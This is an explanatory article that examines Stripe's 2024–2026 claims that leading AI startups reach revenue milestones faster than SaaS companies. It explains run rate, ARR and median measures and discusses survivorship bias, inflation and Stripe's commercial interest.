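# Stripe's 2026 data on how fast AI startups reach revenue milestones compared with SaaS companies

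## What do a revenue milestone, a run rate and SaaS mean?

Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, finds that leading AI startups reach given levels of revenue sooner than software-as-a-service (SaaS) companies did. Stripe's *How leading AI companies build for rapid growth* puts the gap at over 25%. In July 2026, press coverage of Mercor, a three-year-old company that supplies human experts to train AI models, provided a conspicuous case to compare with that finding. The meaning of both depends on a few business terms that companies and journalists often use loosely.

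### What a payment processor can see

Stripe processes card payments for businesses that sell online, and also sells software for billing, invoicing and tax. It says that more than 5 million businesses use its services, directly or through other platforms, and that they generated $1.9 trillion in volume in 2025, equivalent to roughly 1.6% of world GDP. According to the summary of Stripe's *Indexing the AI Economy* (2025), the company served 78% of the Forbes AI 50, the magazine's list of promising AI businesses, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

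A revenue milestone is a fixed level of annualized revenue, such as $1 million or $10 million, together with the date on which a company first crosses it. Stripe can work out these dates without asking the founders, because it has a record of the recipient, amount and date of each payment. The first charge marks the start of sales. To find when a company reached $1 million, Stripe can add up the charges in each later month, multiply by twelve, and take the first month in which the result passes $1 million.

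Stripe also knows when some companies were incorporated, because its Atlas service helps founders incorporate. It can therefore measure how long those companies take to get their first customer. Stripe reports that 20% of Atlas startups now get a paying customer within 30 days of incorporation.

Payment volume is an imperfect proxy for revenue. In *Introducing the Stripe AI Index*, a post on Stripe's economics site, Tedeschi (2026) defines the measure behind one of the company's newer statistics. It counts money paid in, at fixed exchange rates, minus refunds but not chargebacks, which are payments that a bank reverses when a customer disputes them. It excludes payments processed outside Stripe and doesn't reflect costs, profits or the accounting rules for when a sale becomes revenue. In an earlier post, *The SaaSpocalypse was more like a RenaiSaaS*, Tedeschi (2026) warns that payment volume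 is no replacement for an income statement.

Accounting rules can greatly change a company's run rate. Suppose a customer pays $12,000 in January for a year's access to a product. Stripe records $12,000 in January, while an accountant spreads the sale over the year at $1,000 a month. Multiplying the January payment by twelve would give a run rate of $144,000, even though the customer pays only $12,000 a year.

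Payments made outside Stripe can make a company seem to reach a milestone more slowly or more quickly than it did. Maia Josebachvili, Stripe's chief revenue officer for AI, notes in Stripe's *Inside the AI economy* (2026) that many people buy OpenAI's or Anthropic's products through their cloud provider. If that money never passes through Stripe, Stripe's records show the company reaching the milestone later than it did. If a company sells through another processor for two years and then moves to Stripe, its first Stripe charge comes long after its first sale. Unless Stripe screens out such companies, they appear to reach $1 million almost at once.

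### SaaS and AI-native companies

Software as a service (SaaS) is software that customers use over the internet and pay for by subscription, usually at a price per user, or "seat". A firm with ten salespeople might pay $30 a month for each of them to use an online customer database, or $3,600 a year in total. This revenue is fairly easy to predict because it changes mainly when a customer adds seats, drops seats or cancels.

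An AI-native company is one whose core product depends on AI. Tedeschi's examples for the Stripe AI Index are an AI coding assistant, an image generator and a service built specifically for AI companies. A company that adds a chatbot to its accounting software would generally not qualify, and neither would a retailer that uses AI internally. Stripe sorts companies by automated review of their websites, with some human review. Once a company is in the AI group, Stripe counts all of its payments, including any for products unrelated to AI.

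An AI product can also be software as a service (SaaS) in the ordinary sense, as with a coding assistant that runs in a browser and costs $20 a month. In its 2026 indices, however, Stripe groups such products with AI businesses and uses "SaaS" for the rest, so the comparison is between software companies built around AI and other software companies.

Pricing often differs too. In her talk, Josebachvili contrasted the SaaS seat, which costs the same for everyone, with AI products whose value and cost vary widely by user. An engineer may leave AI agents writing code overnight, while another customer asks an occasional question. Stripe says two in three companies on the Forbes AI 50 have some usage-based pricing, which means they charge by the amount consumed, in units such as tokens (the small pieces of text a language model processes) or prepaid credits. Most of them combine it with a subscription.

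### Run rate and ARR

A run rate, or annualized revenue, is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year, usually by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve. A company that bills $1 million in its latest month has a run rate of $12 million.

Its sales over the past year may be half that. If its billings have grown by 16% a month, it billed about $862,000 the month before and about $195,000 eleven months before, for a twelve-month total of roughly $6 million. The run rate is higher because it multiplies the latest and largest month by twelve, whereas the year's actual sales include the smaller earlier months.

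Faster growth makes those earlier months smaller still, so the two figures move further apart. If the latest month's sales are M and the monthly growth rate is g, the sales of the past twelve months are

M × [1 − (1 + g)^−12] × (1 + g) / g

With M at $1 million, the run rate is $12 million in every row below.

| Monthly growth | Sales over the past 12 months | Run rate divided by those sales |
|---|---|---|
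| 0% | $12.0 million | 1.0 |
| 5% | $9.3 million | 1.3 |
| 10% | $7.5 million | 1.6 |
| 16% | $6.0 million | 2.0 |
| 30% | $4.1 million | 2.9 |

Using run rate instead of sales over a full year can double or triple a startup's headline revenue figure, but it makes little difference for a mature company that grows slowly. A startup also reaches milestones earlier by run rate. The company growing at 16% a month passes $12 million by run rate about five months before its sales over a full year add up to that amount.

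A run rate describes a company's current pace of sales, and what the company goes on to bill may be higher or lower. If the same company kept growing at 16% a month, it would bill about $36 million over the next twelve months, three times its run rate. If sales stopped growing, it would bill $12 million, and if customers left, it would bill less.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a large gap between its run rate and its revenue in 2026. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives its revenue as $4.73 billion in the first quarter and more than $11.5 billion in the second, or about $16 billion for the half-year. In July the company reported a run rate above $65 billion. Four times the second-quarter revenue is about $46 billion. The July run rate was higher because money was coming in faster by then than it had, on average, from April to June.

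Companies also differ in how they scale revenue up to a year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of sales to usage-paying customers by 13, multiplies monthly subscription income by 12, and adds the two, according to an unnamed source cited by Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews (quoted in Willison, 2026). Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, so the first part avoids the small distortion caused by months of unequal length. It still assumes that these customers will keep using the product as heavily as they did in those four weeks.

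ARR, or annual recurring revenue, is meant to be stricter than a run rate. A March 2025 article in Fortune described it as the predictable revenue a company can expect over a year, often from subscriptions or contracts. A $500-a-month subscription adds $6,000 to ARR, but a one-time $6,000 payment for a training workshop adds nothing.

Some companies no longer follow that definition. By December, another article in Fortune (2025) called ARR "far from trustworthy" because some companies include one-time deals and revenue from pilots, which are trial projects that a customer may never extend. Suppose a company bills $400,000 in subscriptions in June and $600,000 for a single data project. Its run rate is $12 million, but only $4.8 million of that comes from subscriptions. If the company labels the whole $12 million ARR, an outsider can't tell how much is from subscriptions. It is therefore safest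 to read a published ARR figure as a run rate unless the company says what it has counted.

### Gross revenue, net revenue and gross margin

For companies that sell other people's work, it matters whether a revenue figure is gross or net. Gross revenue is everything that customers are billed. For a company like Mercor, net revenue is what remains after it pays the contractors who do the work. If a company bills an AI developer $100 for an hour of a lawyer's time and pays the lawyer $65, its gross revenue is $100 and its net revenue is $35. Mercor's run rate of more than $2 billion is a gross figure, according to The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation* (2026). Stripe's payment data are also closer to gross revenue, since they measure what customers pay.

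Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product. In the lawyer's case it is 35% of gross revenue. Suppose a conventional software company spends $20 on hosting for every $100 of subscriptions, and an AI company spends $60 on computing for the same $100. Their gross margins are 80% and 40%. All three companies could reach $10 million of gross annualized revenue on the same day but have very different amounts left to pay for staff, research and marketing. Gross margin differs from profit because it is calculated before those expenses are subtracted.

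### Time to a milestone and growth over a year

Stripe publishes two kinds of measures of speed. Time to a milestone is a duration, such as the number of months between a company's first sale and its first $1 million of annualized revenue. A growth rate is a percentage change over a fixed period, such as a 120% rise in payments in a year, which multiplies them by 2.2. A company with a higher growth rate does not necessarily reach a milestone sooner.

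An early revenue milestone can reflect a strong opening month as much as fast growth afterwards. In an invented example, one company sells $40,000 in its opening month and grows by 7% a month, while a second sells $20,000 and grows by 10% a month. A run rate of $1 million requires monthly sales of about $83,300, which the first company reaches after 11 months and the second after 15. The second company still grows faster throughout. Its sales more than triple in a year, while the first company's rise by about 125%. If both keep their pace, the second overtakes the first a little over two years after they start.

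The durations in the example match Stripe's findings. Wing VC's *AI growing faster than SaaS*, an investor's summary of a Financial Times report, gives medians of 11 months for AI startups and nearly 15 for SaaS companies. A median is the middle value when all the values are in order. If five companies take 6, 9, 11, 20 and 40 months, the median is 11, but the average is about 17 because the slowest company pulls it up. A median describes the middle company in the chosen group, so a median for a hundred of the fastest-growing companies is a poor guide to how long an ordinary startup takes.

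Stripe has measured the time to a milestone from several starting points. The 11 months run from the first sale, so they exclude any years a company spent on research beforehand. The Atlas figure runs from incorporation. In the announcement of its 2025 annual letter, Stripe counts from launch and reports that twice as many companies reached $10 million of ARR within three months of launching in 2025 as in 2024. That increase may partly reflect a larger number of new companies, since more companies joined Stripe in 2025 than in any previous year.

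According to the same announcement, businesses in the 2025 cohort grew around 50% faster than those in the 2024 cohort. A cohort is a group that shares a starting period, in this case the year the companies joined Stripe. These cohorts include new businesses of every kind, not only AI companies. If the 2024 cohort had grown by 40%, for example, growing 50% faster would mean growing by 60%, not 90%. The announcement does not give the underlying rates, and the comparison does not show how many months a typical business in either cohort took to reach its first million.

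## How did Stripe compare AI startups with SaaS companies, and is the comparison fair?

The claim that AI startups outpace SaaS companies goes back to September 2024, when Stripe gave the Financial Times an analysis of its payment records. According to Indie Hackers' *Stripe*, an article on a site for independent founders, Stripe compared the 100 highest-grossing privately held AI companies on its platform as of July 31, 2024, with a similar group of promising SaaS startups as of July 2018. The AI companies took a median of 11 months to reach $1 million, compared with 15 months for the SaaS companies. The gap was much wider at $30 million, which took the AI companies about 20 months and the SaaS companies well over 60.

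Patrick Collison, Stripe's chief executive, wrote in an X post quoted by Wing VC that AI-native businesses were growing "meaningfully faster than the fastest-growing SaaS antecedents". He was comparing leaders with earlier leaders, but some accounts of the analysis overstated the result. Indie Hackers concluded that AI startups grow faster "on average", although Stripe had looked only at a hundred of the largest. Gülen (2024), in *Stripe data shows AI startups scaling to $30M revenue in 20 months*, wrote that leading AI startups took "as little as 11 months" to reach $1 million, but 11 months was the median, so about half of the companies got there sooner.

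Wing VC also described the AI group as Stripe's 100 fastest-growing AI customers, not its highest-grossing ones. If Stripe had picked companies for their growth, a finding that they grew fast would mean little. Stripe defined both groups by revenue in a later chart, which makes the Indie Hackers version more likely.

### The months behind "25% faster" and "three times faster"

Stripe published a second comparison in its February 2025 annual letter. The median time to reach $5 million in annualized revenue was 24 months for the top 100 AI companies by revenue in 2024 and 37 months for the top 100 SaaS companies by revenue in 2018 (Stripe, 2025). In June 2025, Stripe published *Indexing the AI Economy*, a report on payment data from the top 100 AI companies on its platform. In its summary of the report, Stripe repeats that AI startups reach revenue milestones "much faster" than earlier tech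 startups but doesn't give the times in months.

The later figures come from interviews with Emily Glassberg Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI. In autumn 2025, in the Latent Space podcast episode *Agentic Commerce Protocol and building the Economic Infrastructure for AI*, she described a comparison of the 100 highest-grossing AI companies on Stripe with the 100 highest-grossing SaaS companies of five years earlier. She said the AI companies reached $1 million, $10 million and $30 million two to three times as fast. Her newest figure, from 2026, is in Every's *Transcript*. Among the top 100 AI companies, those that reach $30 million of ARR do so in about 18 months, three times faster than the top 100 SaaS companies of 2018.

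In Stripe's 2026 conference talk, Josebachvili compared AI with SaaS companies by the number of countries they sold in, and for revenue she gave annual growth rates. The talk had no comparable table of months to revenue milestones, so the claim is still based on the figures from 2024 and 2025.

| Annualized revenue | AI companies | SaaS companies | Reduction in time | SaaS time divided by AI time |
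|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (2024 analysis) | 11 months | 15 months | 27% | 1.4 |
| $5 million (2025 letter) | 24 months | 37 months | 35% | 1.5 |
| $30 million (2024 analysis) | about 20 months | well over 60 months | more than 67% | more than 3 |
| $30 million (2026 interview) | about 18 months | not stated | not stated | 3, according to Sands |

The "over 25% faster" on Stripe's website matches the $1 million milestone, which AI startups reached four months sooner than the 15 months SaaS companies took, or in 27% less time. "Three times faster" matches only the $30 million milestone, so the two claims are compatible if each is applied to its own milestone.

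Some claims about how fast AI startups grow go beyond Stripe's published figures. A Product Marketing Alliance page for marketing professionals, *Most AI leaders don’t fail on the product. They fail on scaling*, appears to offer the same playbook that Stripe advertises with the 25% figure. According to the page, AI startups founded since 2020 reached $1 million and $5 million "3x faster than ever before". If the AI median at $5 million is 24 months, a threefold gap would require a SaaS median of 72 months, almost twice the 37 that Stripe published. The page may be using a different comparison, since it does not name the earlier companies. Sands told Every that AI companies reach $1 million and $5 million "orders of magnitude faster" than the SaaS leaders did. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, while Stripe's figures give factors of 1.4 and 1.5.

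TBPN Digest's *Stripe data shows AI companies reaching $100M ARR in 24 months* (2025), published on the day of the 2025 letter, made a worse mistake. It gave 24 and 37 months as the times to $100 million, but Stripe's chart stops at $5 million, a twentieth of that. The error is easy to spot because the same article reports that Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, passed $100 million in roughly three years. If the median top AI company had needed only 24 months, Cursor would have been slower than most of its peers, yet Stripe had held it up as an example of record pace.

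### Why $30 million seems to take less time than $5 million

Stripe's median times for AI companies seem contradictory, at about 20 months to reach $30 million but 24 months to reach $5 million, even though a growing company has to pass $5 million first.

The starting point may be part of the answer. The 2024 medians are measured from a company's first sale, which Gülen specifies as its first on Stripe's platform. The 2025 chart is in months, with no stated starting event. If Stripe counted from the company's founding that time, the 24 months would include any time the company spent building a product before it had anything to sell.

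Stripe does sometimes count from an earlier date, as it did for Cursor. In its February 2025 letter, Stripe credited the company with over $100 million of recurring revenue "in just 3 years". Josebachvili dates the launch of Cursor's editor to 2023, at most 26 months before the letter, so the three years must have begun before the launch.

The two medians also cover different companies. The $30 million median can include only companies that have already reached $30 million, so it leaves out slower companies that may count towards the $5 million median. Suppose five companies reach $5 million after 6, 12, 24, 30 and 36 months, a median of 24 months. By the date of the study, only the three fastest have reached $30 million, after 14, 20 and 34 months, a median of 20 months. All three took longer to reach $30 million than $5 million, yet the median for $30 million is lower. Sands's phrase in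 the Every interview, "the ones that reach $30 million", fits this way of counting.

Stripe has not explained the discrepancy, and both causes could contribute to it. The SaaS medians of 15, 37 and well over 60 months rise in the expected order, but they would under either explanation.

Subtracting one median from another can therefore mislead. Wing VC reports that AI startups went from $1 million to $30 million five times faster than SaaS companies. Subtracting the published medians gives about that ratio, with 9 months for AI startups (20 minus 11) and 45 for SaaS companies (60 minus 15). But if the companies in the $30 million median are only the fastest of those in the $1 million median, 9 months is not the typical time for any fixed group. Indie Hackers applies the factor of five to the whole period from first sale to $30 million, but its own figures of about 20 months for AI startups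 and well over 60 for SaaS companies give a factor of a little more than three.

### Companies that have not arrived yet

Missing companies can also distort the comparison with SaaS. In a young group, only the fastest companies have had time to reach a milestone, so a median that counts only companies that have reached it makes the whole group look fast.

Suppose nine firms make their first sale on the same day and take 10, 14, 18, 22, 26, 30, 36, 42 and 48 months to reach a milestone. The median is 26 months. An analyst who checks at month 24 can count only the four firms that have reached the milestone, and reports a median of 16 months. If the analyst checks the same firms again at month 36, seven have reached it and the reported median is 22. The analyst doesn't get the correct median until month 48, when all nine have reached it.

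The analyst could compare these firms with nine SaaS firms that have exactly the same nine times but started many years earlier, so they have all reached the milestone. At month 24, the analyst would report 16 months for the young firms and 26 for the SaaS firms. The young firms would seem 1.6 times as fast, although the two groups differ only in age. Stripe's ratio at $5 million is 1.5. The example shows that this effect can be as large as Stripe's gap, but it does not prove that the effect causes the gap.

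Stripe's two groups probably did differ in age in this way. Much of the AI boom came after OpenAI released ChatGPT, though some of the AI companies were older. A company that made its first sale just after that release, in December 2022, had been selling for 20 months on July 31, 2024. If it had reached $30 million by then, it must have taken 20 months or less.

The SaaS companies had more time to reach the milestone than the AI startups. If Stripe's records for them stopped in July 2018, a median of well over 60 months means that at least half of those counted had started selling by mid-2013, within two years of Stripe's public launch in September 2011. Stripe may instead have kept tracking the group after 2018. In both cases, slow SaaS companies had time to reach the milestone and be included in the median.

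Picking companies by revenue on a fixed date also makes a young industry look faster. A company that has been selling for 18 months can be among the hundred largest only if it grew very fast, while one that has been selling for six years may have got there slowly. The top hundred in a young industry will therefore include few slow growers, even if the industry has many.

Statisticians have a standard remedy for incomplete observation, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which keeps the unfinished cases in the calculation. Each time a firm arrives, the analyst works out what share of the firms still under observation and below the milestone remains below it, then multiplies these shares together. For the nine firms at month 24, the share still below the milestone is

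8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 5/9, or about 56%

Since more than half of the companies have not yet reached the milestone, the analyst would report a median of more than 24 months instead of 16. The estimator also works when companies have been selling for different lengths of time, but it would not remove the bias from choosing the top hundred by revenue. To avoid that bias, Stripe would have to choose its companies at the start, for example every AI company with a first sale in 2023, and follow both the failures and the successes. Some of the figures Stripe published in 2026 do group companies by starting year.

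Neither the 2025 letter nor Stripe's public page for *Indexing the AI Economy* describes a correction of this kind or gives the number of companies behind each median. It would help to know how many of the hundred AI companies, and how many of the hundred SaaS companies, had reached $30 million by month 20.

Stripe can reasonably defend the comparison at the lowest milestone, $1 million, because nearly all of the hundred largest companies will have passed it, so hardly any are missing from the median. The comparison is harder to defend at higher milestones, and the ratio is most dramatic at $30 million.

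Leaving out slow companies lowers a median, but it can't explain all the evidence of speed. Josebachvili told Stripe's conference that Lovable, which sells an AI tool for building apps, reported $100 million in revenue in eight months. The median time to $30 million also fell after 2024, from about 20 months to about 18. It should have risen if the only change had been slower companies reaching that milestone and entering the data. Because the top hundred companies changed over those years, the fall doesn't show that any given company sped up, but it does suggest that very fast companies kept appearing.

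### Winners against winners

Both of Stripe's groups include only companies that succeeded. Stripe left out AI startups that never found customers and SaaS companies that failed before 2018, so the medians don't measure a founder's chances of ever reaching $1 million.

This matters less than it might seem for Collison's claim, because he was talking about the fastest companies in both periods. Venture investors also care mostly about the few companies that grow very large, so comparing leaders is more useful to them than comparing ordinary startups. Stripe at least used the same cutoff for both groups, taking the top hundred companies in each.

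The comparison may be less even than it looks, because a hundred companies are a larger share of a small pool than of a large one. Suppose that in both periods one startup in 50 reaches $5 million within 24 months. A pool of 1,000 startups would contain 20 such companies, and a pool of 5,000 would contain 100. The top hundred from the larger pool could then all have taken 24 months or less, while 80 of the top hundred from the smaller pool would have taken longer, even though the odds of fast growth are the same in both. To rule this out, Stripe would have to publish how many AI companies it had in 2024 and how many SaaS companies it had in 2018, or compare the top 1% of each.

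The groups in the 2024 analysis may not match in two other ways. The AI companies were the highest-grossing, but Indie Hackers describes the SaaS companies as "promising", so someone may have chosen them by judgment rather than by revenue. The AI companies were also all privately held. If Stripe required the same of the SaaS companies, it would have excluded successes that had already gone public by 2018, such as Shopify and Twilio. The 2025 chart avoids the first problem by ranking both groups by revenue, and it still shows a 13-month gap.

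### Is SaaS in 2018 a fair yardstick?

Wing VC treats Stripe's analysis as a comparison of two young industries, calling 2018 the year "widely considered the beginning of the SaaS era". That date seems too late, because Salesforce, which sells customer databases by subscription, had been a listed company since 2004. By 2018 SaaS companies were entering markets with established competitors, while many AI companies in 2023 were selling something that no one had sold before. SaaS in the early 2000s might be the right comparison for an industry's early years, but Stripe has no data from that period because it did not yet exist.

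Much besides AI changed between 2018 and 2024, including prices. On the forum Hacker News, one commenter suggested that inflation alone might explain faster revenue growth. Another, keeda, replied that inflation below 3% could hardly matter to startups that go from nothing to over a million dollars in less than a year.

The reply is right about growth within a single year, but Stripe's groups are at least six years apart. US consumer prices rose by about 25% between July 2018 and July 2024, so $1 million in 2024 was worth about as much as $800,000 in 2018. At 10% growth a month, the invented company that needed 15 months to reach $1 million would pass $800,000 after 13. If software prices rose in line with consumer prices, inflation could explain about two of the four months by which AI startups were faster than SaaS companies to reach $1 million.

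Inflation explains much less of the gap at higher milestones. A SaaS company growing by 8% a month passes $4 million about three months before it passes $5 million, so adjusting for inflation would cut the 13-month gap at $5 million to about ten months. A similar adjustment at $30 million would take about three months off a gap of more than 40 months.

Selling online also became easier. In its review of 2025, Stripe wrote that revenue was growing faster among startups of all kinds that incorporate through its Atlas service because new companies could start charging more easily. It credited better developer tools and improvements in payments and compliance. A SaaS company in 2014 had none of these advantages. Wing VC also points to the pandemic, which had made remote and digital work normal by the time the AI companies began selling.

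Stripe's own service also improved, which complicates the measurement. Indie Hackers reports that 56% of the revenue of the AI companies in the 2024 analysis came from outside the United States. In the Latent Space interview, Sands said she was seeing wider adoption of AI abroad than she had expected, but that it was hard to separate a real spread of AI from the effect of Stripe opening in more countries and accepting more payment methods. The same difficulty affects the comparison with 2018. If a customer in Brazil or India could not easily pay a SaaS company through Stripe in 2015, that company would have reached its milestones later in Stripe's records, even if foreign demand for its product was just as strong.

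Comparing AI startups with other software startups from the same years would separate the effect of AI from these general changes. If non-AI companies that began selling in 2023 also reached $5 million in about 24 months, AI would not be the cause of the gap. If they still took 37 months, the case that AI caused it would be much stronger.

Stripe has the records to compare AI startups with other recent startups. In November 2025 it released an index of revenue growth since January 2020 at software startups in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. According to PPC Land's *US software startups accelerate ahead of Europe, Stripe data shows*, American startups pulled ahead of the others even when Stripe excluded AI companies. So Stripe can identify recent startups outside AI, and something other than selling AI products seems to have helped the American ones. However,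 the index tracks growth by region and doesn't show how many months startups took to reach revenue milestones.

Comparing AI startups with SaaS startups from the same years would also have flaws. By 2024, many of the most ambitious founders and much of the venture capital had moved to AI, so the remaining software startups might be weaker than the SaaS leaders of 2018. Others had added AI features, which would blur the line between the groups. A group from 2018 is free of generative AI and dates from a time when SaaS attracted talented founders and plenty of money. Publishing both comparisons would be sensible.

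SaaS companies took more than three times as long as AI startups to reach $30 million, and none of the general changes seems large enough to explain that gap. Inflation and easier payment could plausibly explain most of the four-month gap at $1 million, so the "over 25% faster" claim is weaker than the one about $30 million. But missing companies distort the $30 million figure most, so neither figure cleanly measures what AI itself contributes.

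### What Stripe sees and what it sells

Stripe has an unusually wide view of the AI industry. According to its 2025 letter, 78% of the Forbes AI 50 used Stripe, and the other 11 companies did not yet sell a product online. By August 2026, the share had risen to 88% of that year's list, or 44 companies, according to *Mapping the AI economy* by Tiwari, a product lead at Stripe. Tiwari puts the total number of AI companies Stripe serves in the thousands.

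These figures count customers, not revenue. A company on the Forbes list may use Stripe but collect payment for its largest contracts elsewhere. Forbes also selects only private companies it considers promising, so the fact that 88% of them use Stripe doesn't show that Stripe handles 88% of AI spending.

The comparison depends equally on how much of the SaaS industry Stripe covers. Stripe reported in 2025 that it served 80% of the Forbes Cloud 100, a similar list of private cloud-software companies, which suggests that it now covers both industries about equally well, but the letter has no figure for 2018. Many SaaS companies of that period sold annual contracts to large businesses, which often pay by invoice. If the strongest of them did little business through Stripe, the top hundred SaaS companies on its platform would have grown more slowly than the top hundred in the industry, and the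 AI group would look faster by comparison. But Stripe's records also miss AI companies' sales through cloud providers, which makes those companies look slower than they are.

Stripe also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it earns money from AI companies' payments and from the software it sells them. In the letter that included the milestone chart, Stripe described its billing product as "emerging as the revenue engine of the AI era" and said the group of products around it had passed a $500 million run rate. A year later, Stripe expected that group's successor to reach $1 billion during 2026. On the web pages for *Indexing the AI Economy* and for the playbook with the "over 25% faster" claim, Stripe asks readers to submit their details, then describes its products. Tiwari's article on AI spending by country also ends with an invitation to contact Stripe about infrastructure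 for global growth.

That interest is a poor reason to suspect Stripe of inventing numbers. Its data comes from actual customer payments, which are harder to inflate than the ARR founders announce to the press. Stripe sells the same services to SaaS companies, so it gains little from making them look slow. Sands has also volunteered less flattering findings, including that individual AI companies keep slightly fewer of their customers than SaaS companies did. And keeda points out that investors, including the startup accelerator Y Combinator, report record revenue growth from their own portfolios, although they too profit when AI companies look attractive.

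Stripe's commercial interest is more likely to affect which results it publishes and how it words them. Results for the top hundred companies are better advertising than a full distribution that includes failures, and "3x faster" promotes a playbook better than 11 months against 15. The letter's chart is more dependable because it specifies both groups, the milestone and the number of months, but anyone trying to reproduce it would still need to know when Stripe started counting and how many companies had reached the milestone.

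## What did Stripe report in 2026 about the speed of new companies?

Most of the speed figures that Stripe published or repeated in 2026 compare companies that joined Stripe in one year with companies that joined slightly earlier, whatever they sell. The older 24-against-37-month comparison was between leading AI companies and the leading SaaS companies of 2018. Grouping companies by starting year avoids some of the bias that comes from picking winners afterwards, but figures that cover all kinds of companies are weaker evidence about AI.

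### The annual letter

In its annual letter for 2025, published on 24 February, Stripe (2026) reported that the 2025 cohort of new companies grew 50% faster and that the number of companies reaching $10 million of ARR within three months doubled. It also reported that 57% of the new companies were outside the United States.

It is unclear whether "50% faster" describes the typical company or the cohort's combined payments, which a few very large companies could dominate.

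The $10 million claim is about a tiny minority of companies. To reach that run rate within three months of opening, a company must bill about $833,000 in a single month. Stripe did not publish the number of companies that did this, and the passage of the letter reprinted in *Still increasing the GDP of the internet*, by a16z (a venture capital firm that has invested in Stripe), has no counts either. The claim would be true whether the number rose from 10 to 20 or from 200 to 400.

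The number of fast starters may have doubled partly because more companies joined Stripe. Stripe has not said how many more joined, but Patrick Collison (2025) reports in *Atlas Year* that Atlas incorporations rose by 36% in a year. If sign-ups across Stripe grew at that rate, the share of new companies that were fast starters would have risen by about 47% (2 ÷ 1.36 = 1.47).

Many of those fast starters probably sell AI products, as Lovable does, but Stripe did not say how many. Heath (2026), in *Why Stripe isn't worried about an AI bubble*, observes that AI had become the organizing theme of the letter and asks how much of the 34% growth in Stripe's total payment volume came from AI companies. The closest answer came in August, when Stripe (2026) told investors that the share of its own revenue from AI companies was more than doubling each year. Stripe did not give the share itself, which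 could have risen from 3% to 7%, for example, or from 15% to 31%.

### The Atlas review

Stripe's figures for Atlas companies are more detailed. Its review of 2025, published before the year ended, covers 23,000 companies that incorporated through Atlas that year. Stripe reports that the share charging a customer within 30 days rose from 8% in 2020 to 20%, and that the median startup's revenue in its first six months was 39% higher than a year earlier. Stripe repeated the review's best-known number in the February letter.

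Startups began taking payments sooner partly because Atlas changed its paperwork requirements. Until January 2025, founders needed an Employer Identification Number, a US tax number, before they could take payments through Atlas. Founders outside the United States could wait up to five months for one during tax season. Atlas then began letting companies charge customers immediately. Among startups that took a payment within three months, the median time to the first payment fell from 38 days in 2024 to 34 in 2025.

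Shorter paperwork delays may also have contributed to the revenue growth, which Stripe treats as a separate development. Suppose a founder in Nigeria incorporated in February 2024 and waited five months for the number. She had only one month to sell during her company's first six. A similar founder who incorporated a year later could sell for all six months. If Stripe counts the six months from incorporation, some of the 39% comes from the extra selling time. The effect could be sizeable, since 44% of Atlas startups are based outside the United States.

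The 39% almost certainly leaves out companies that sold nothing. Stripe also reports that revenue at the 10th percentile, the level that nine in ten companies exceed, rose by 18%. A percentage rise needs a starting value above zero, so at least nine in ten of the companies in the calculation must have had revenue. That is unlikely to be true of all Atlas companies, since only 20% charge anyone in their first month. The median therefore probably describes the typical company that found customers. It also excludes companies that incorporated in the second half of 2025, because they weren't yet six months old when the review appeared.

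Revenue grew faster at higher percentiles, rising by 52% at the 90th and, according to Collison, by 67% at the 99th. Stripe published no dollar amounts, so the median's 39% increase could have been from $1,000 to $1,390 or from $10,000 to $13,900.

The number of startups that made $100,000 within six months rose by 56%, and they took 108 days to do it, compared with 121 the year before. Incorporations rose by 36%, so the share of companies reaching $100,000 in that time rose by only about 15%. Collison noted that both the number of startups and the fraction reaching this level had increased, and wrote that he was "not exactly sure how to explain this".

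A later Atlas analysis, *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026), however, reports that the median six-month revenue of startups with a single founder was 23% lower in 2025 than in 2024, while revenue at the top decile was 19% higher. Top-decile revenue was 61 times the median in 2025. The two changes imply that this ratio was about 40 in 2024, so it grew by about half in one year.

Solo founders accounted for 63% of the C corporations (the usual legal form for a startup that wants investors) formed through Atlas in the second quarter of 2026. If their median fell by 23% while the median for all startups rose by 39%, either companies with several founders did far better than before or the two analyses counted different companies. Carey, who also wrote the review, does not explain the difference between the two figures. The later analysis could include companies from the second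 half of 2025, and it may treat companies without revenue differently. Until Stripe explains the difference, the 39% increase is weak evidence about the typical new company.

### Growth rates and a chart at Sessions

At Stripe's Sessions conference in late April 2026, Josebachvili said that the top AI companies had grown by 120% in 2025 and by 175% so far in 2026. She described the second rate as nearly tripling in one year, so it presumably measures growth from the same months of 2025, not growth since January. Revenue doubles in about ten and a half months at a steady 120% a year, and in a little over eight months at 175%.

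Josebachvili did not define "top" or say whether the rates were medians or growth in combined revenue. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose ten companies each have $10 million in revenue. If nine grow by 80% and the tenth grows tenfold, their combined revenue rises by 162%, but median growth is only 80%. She cited Anthropic's rise from a run rate of $1 billion to $30 billion in little more than a year, which could dominate a total that included it.

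Stripe seems to have used different groups of leading AI companies even within the conference. Josebachvili said AI companies sold in 42 countries in their first year, while Sands said the median company in the top 100 AI startups sold in 55. If the group behind the growth rates also changed between 2025 and 2026, some of the apparent acceleration could come from newer, faster companies replacing slower ones.

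In Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote* at the conference, Patrick Collison also presented a chart that Stripe had never shown in public, of the number of new businesses launching on Stripe each month since 2019. The line jumps at the start of the pandemic, stays high, and then climbs steeply from the beginning of 2026, in what he called a "parabolic rise in new firm creation". He read out no numbers. SiliconANGLE's *Agentic opportunity* (2026) compared the curve to a hockey stick but also gave no numbers.

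More businesses can launch on Stripe because people are founding more of them or because more founders choose Stripe. Figures in the Atlas review allow an estimate of the split in 2025 for companies that incorporate in Delaware, the most popular state for startups. Formations of Delaware C corporations rose by 28% that year, while Atlas incorporations rose by 36%. Most of Atlas's growth therefore matched a wider increase, and a gain of about 6% in its market share would account for the rest. Stripe has not published equivalent figures for the businesses in the 2026 chart.

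The next day, Sands shared the stage with John Collison in *Indexing the economy* and gave revenue figures for Atlas companies by year of incorporation. The 2025 companies had together earned twice as much as the 2024 companies had at the same point, and the 2026 companies were on track for five times the revenue of the 2025 companies.

These totals depend on both the number of companies and the revenue of each. With 36% more companies, a doubled total means about 47% more revenue per company. The median rose somewhat less, by 39%, which would be expected if the largest companies gained most. The fivefold figure is harder to interpret. Sands gave no company count for 2026, and only a few months of the year had passed, so a few exceptional companies could account for much of it.

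### "The beginning of the singularity"

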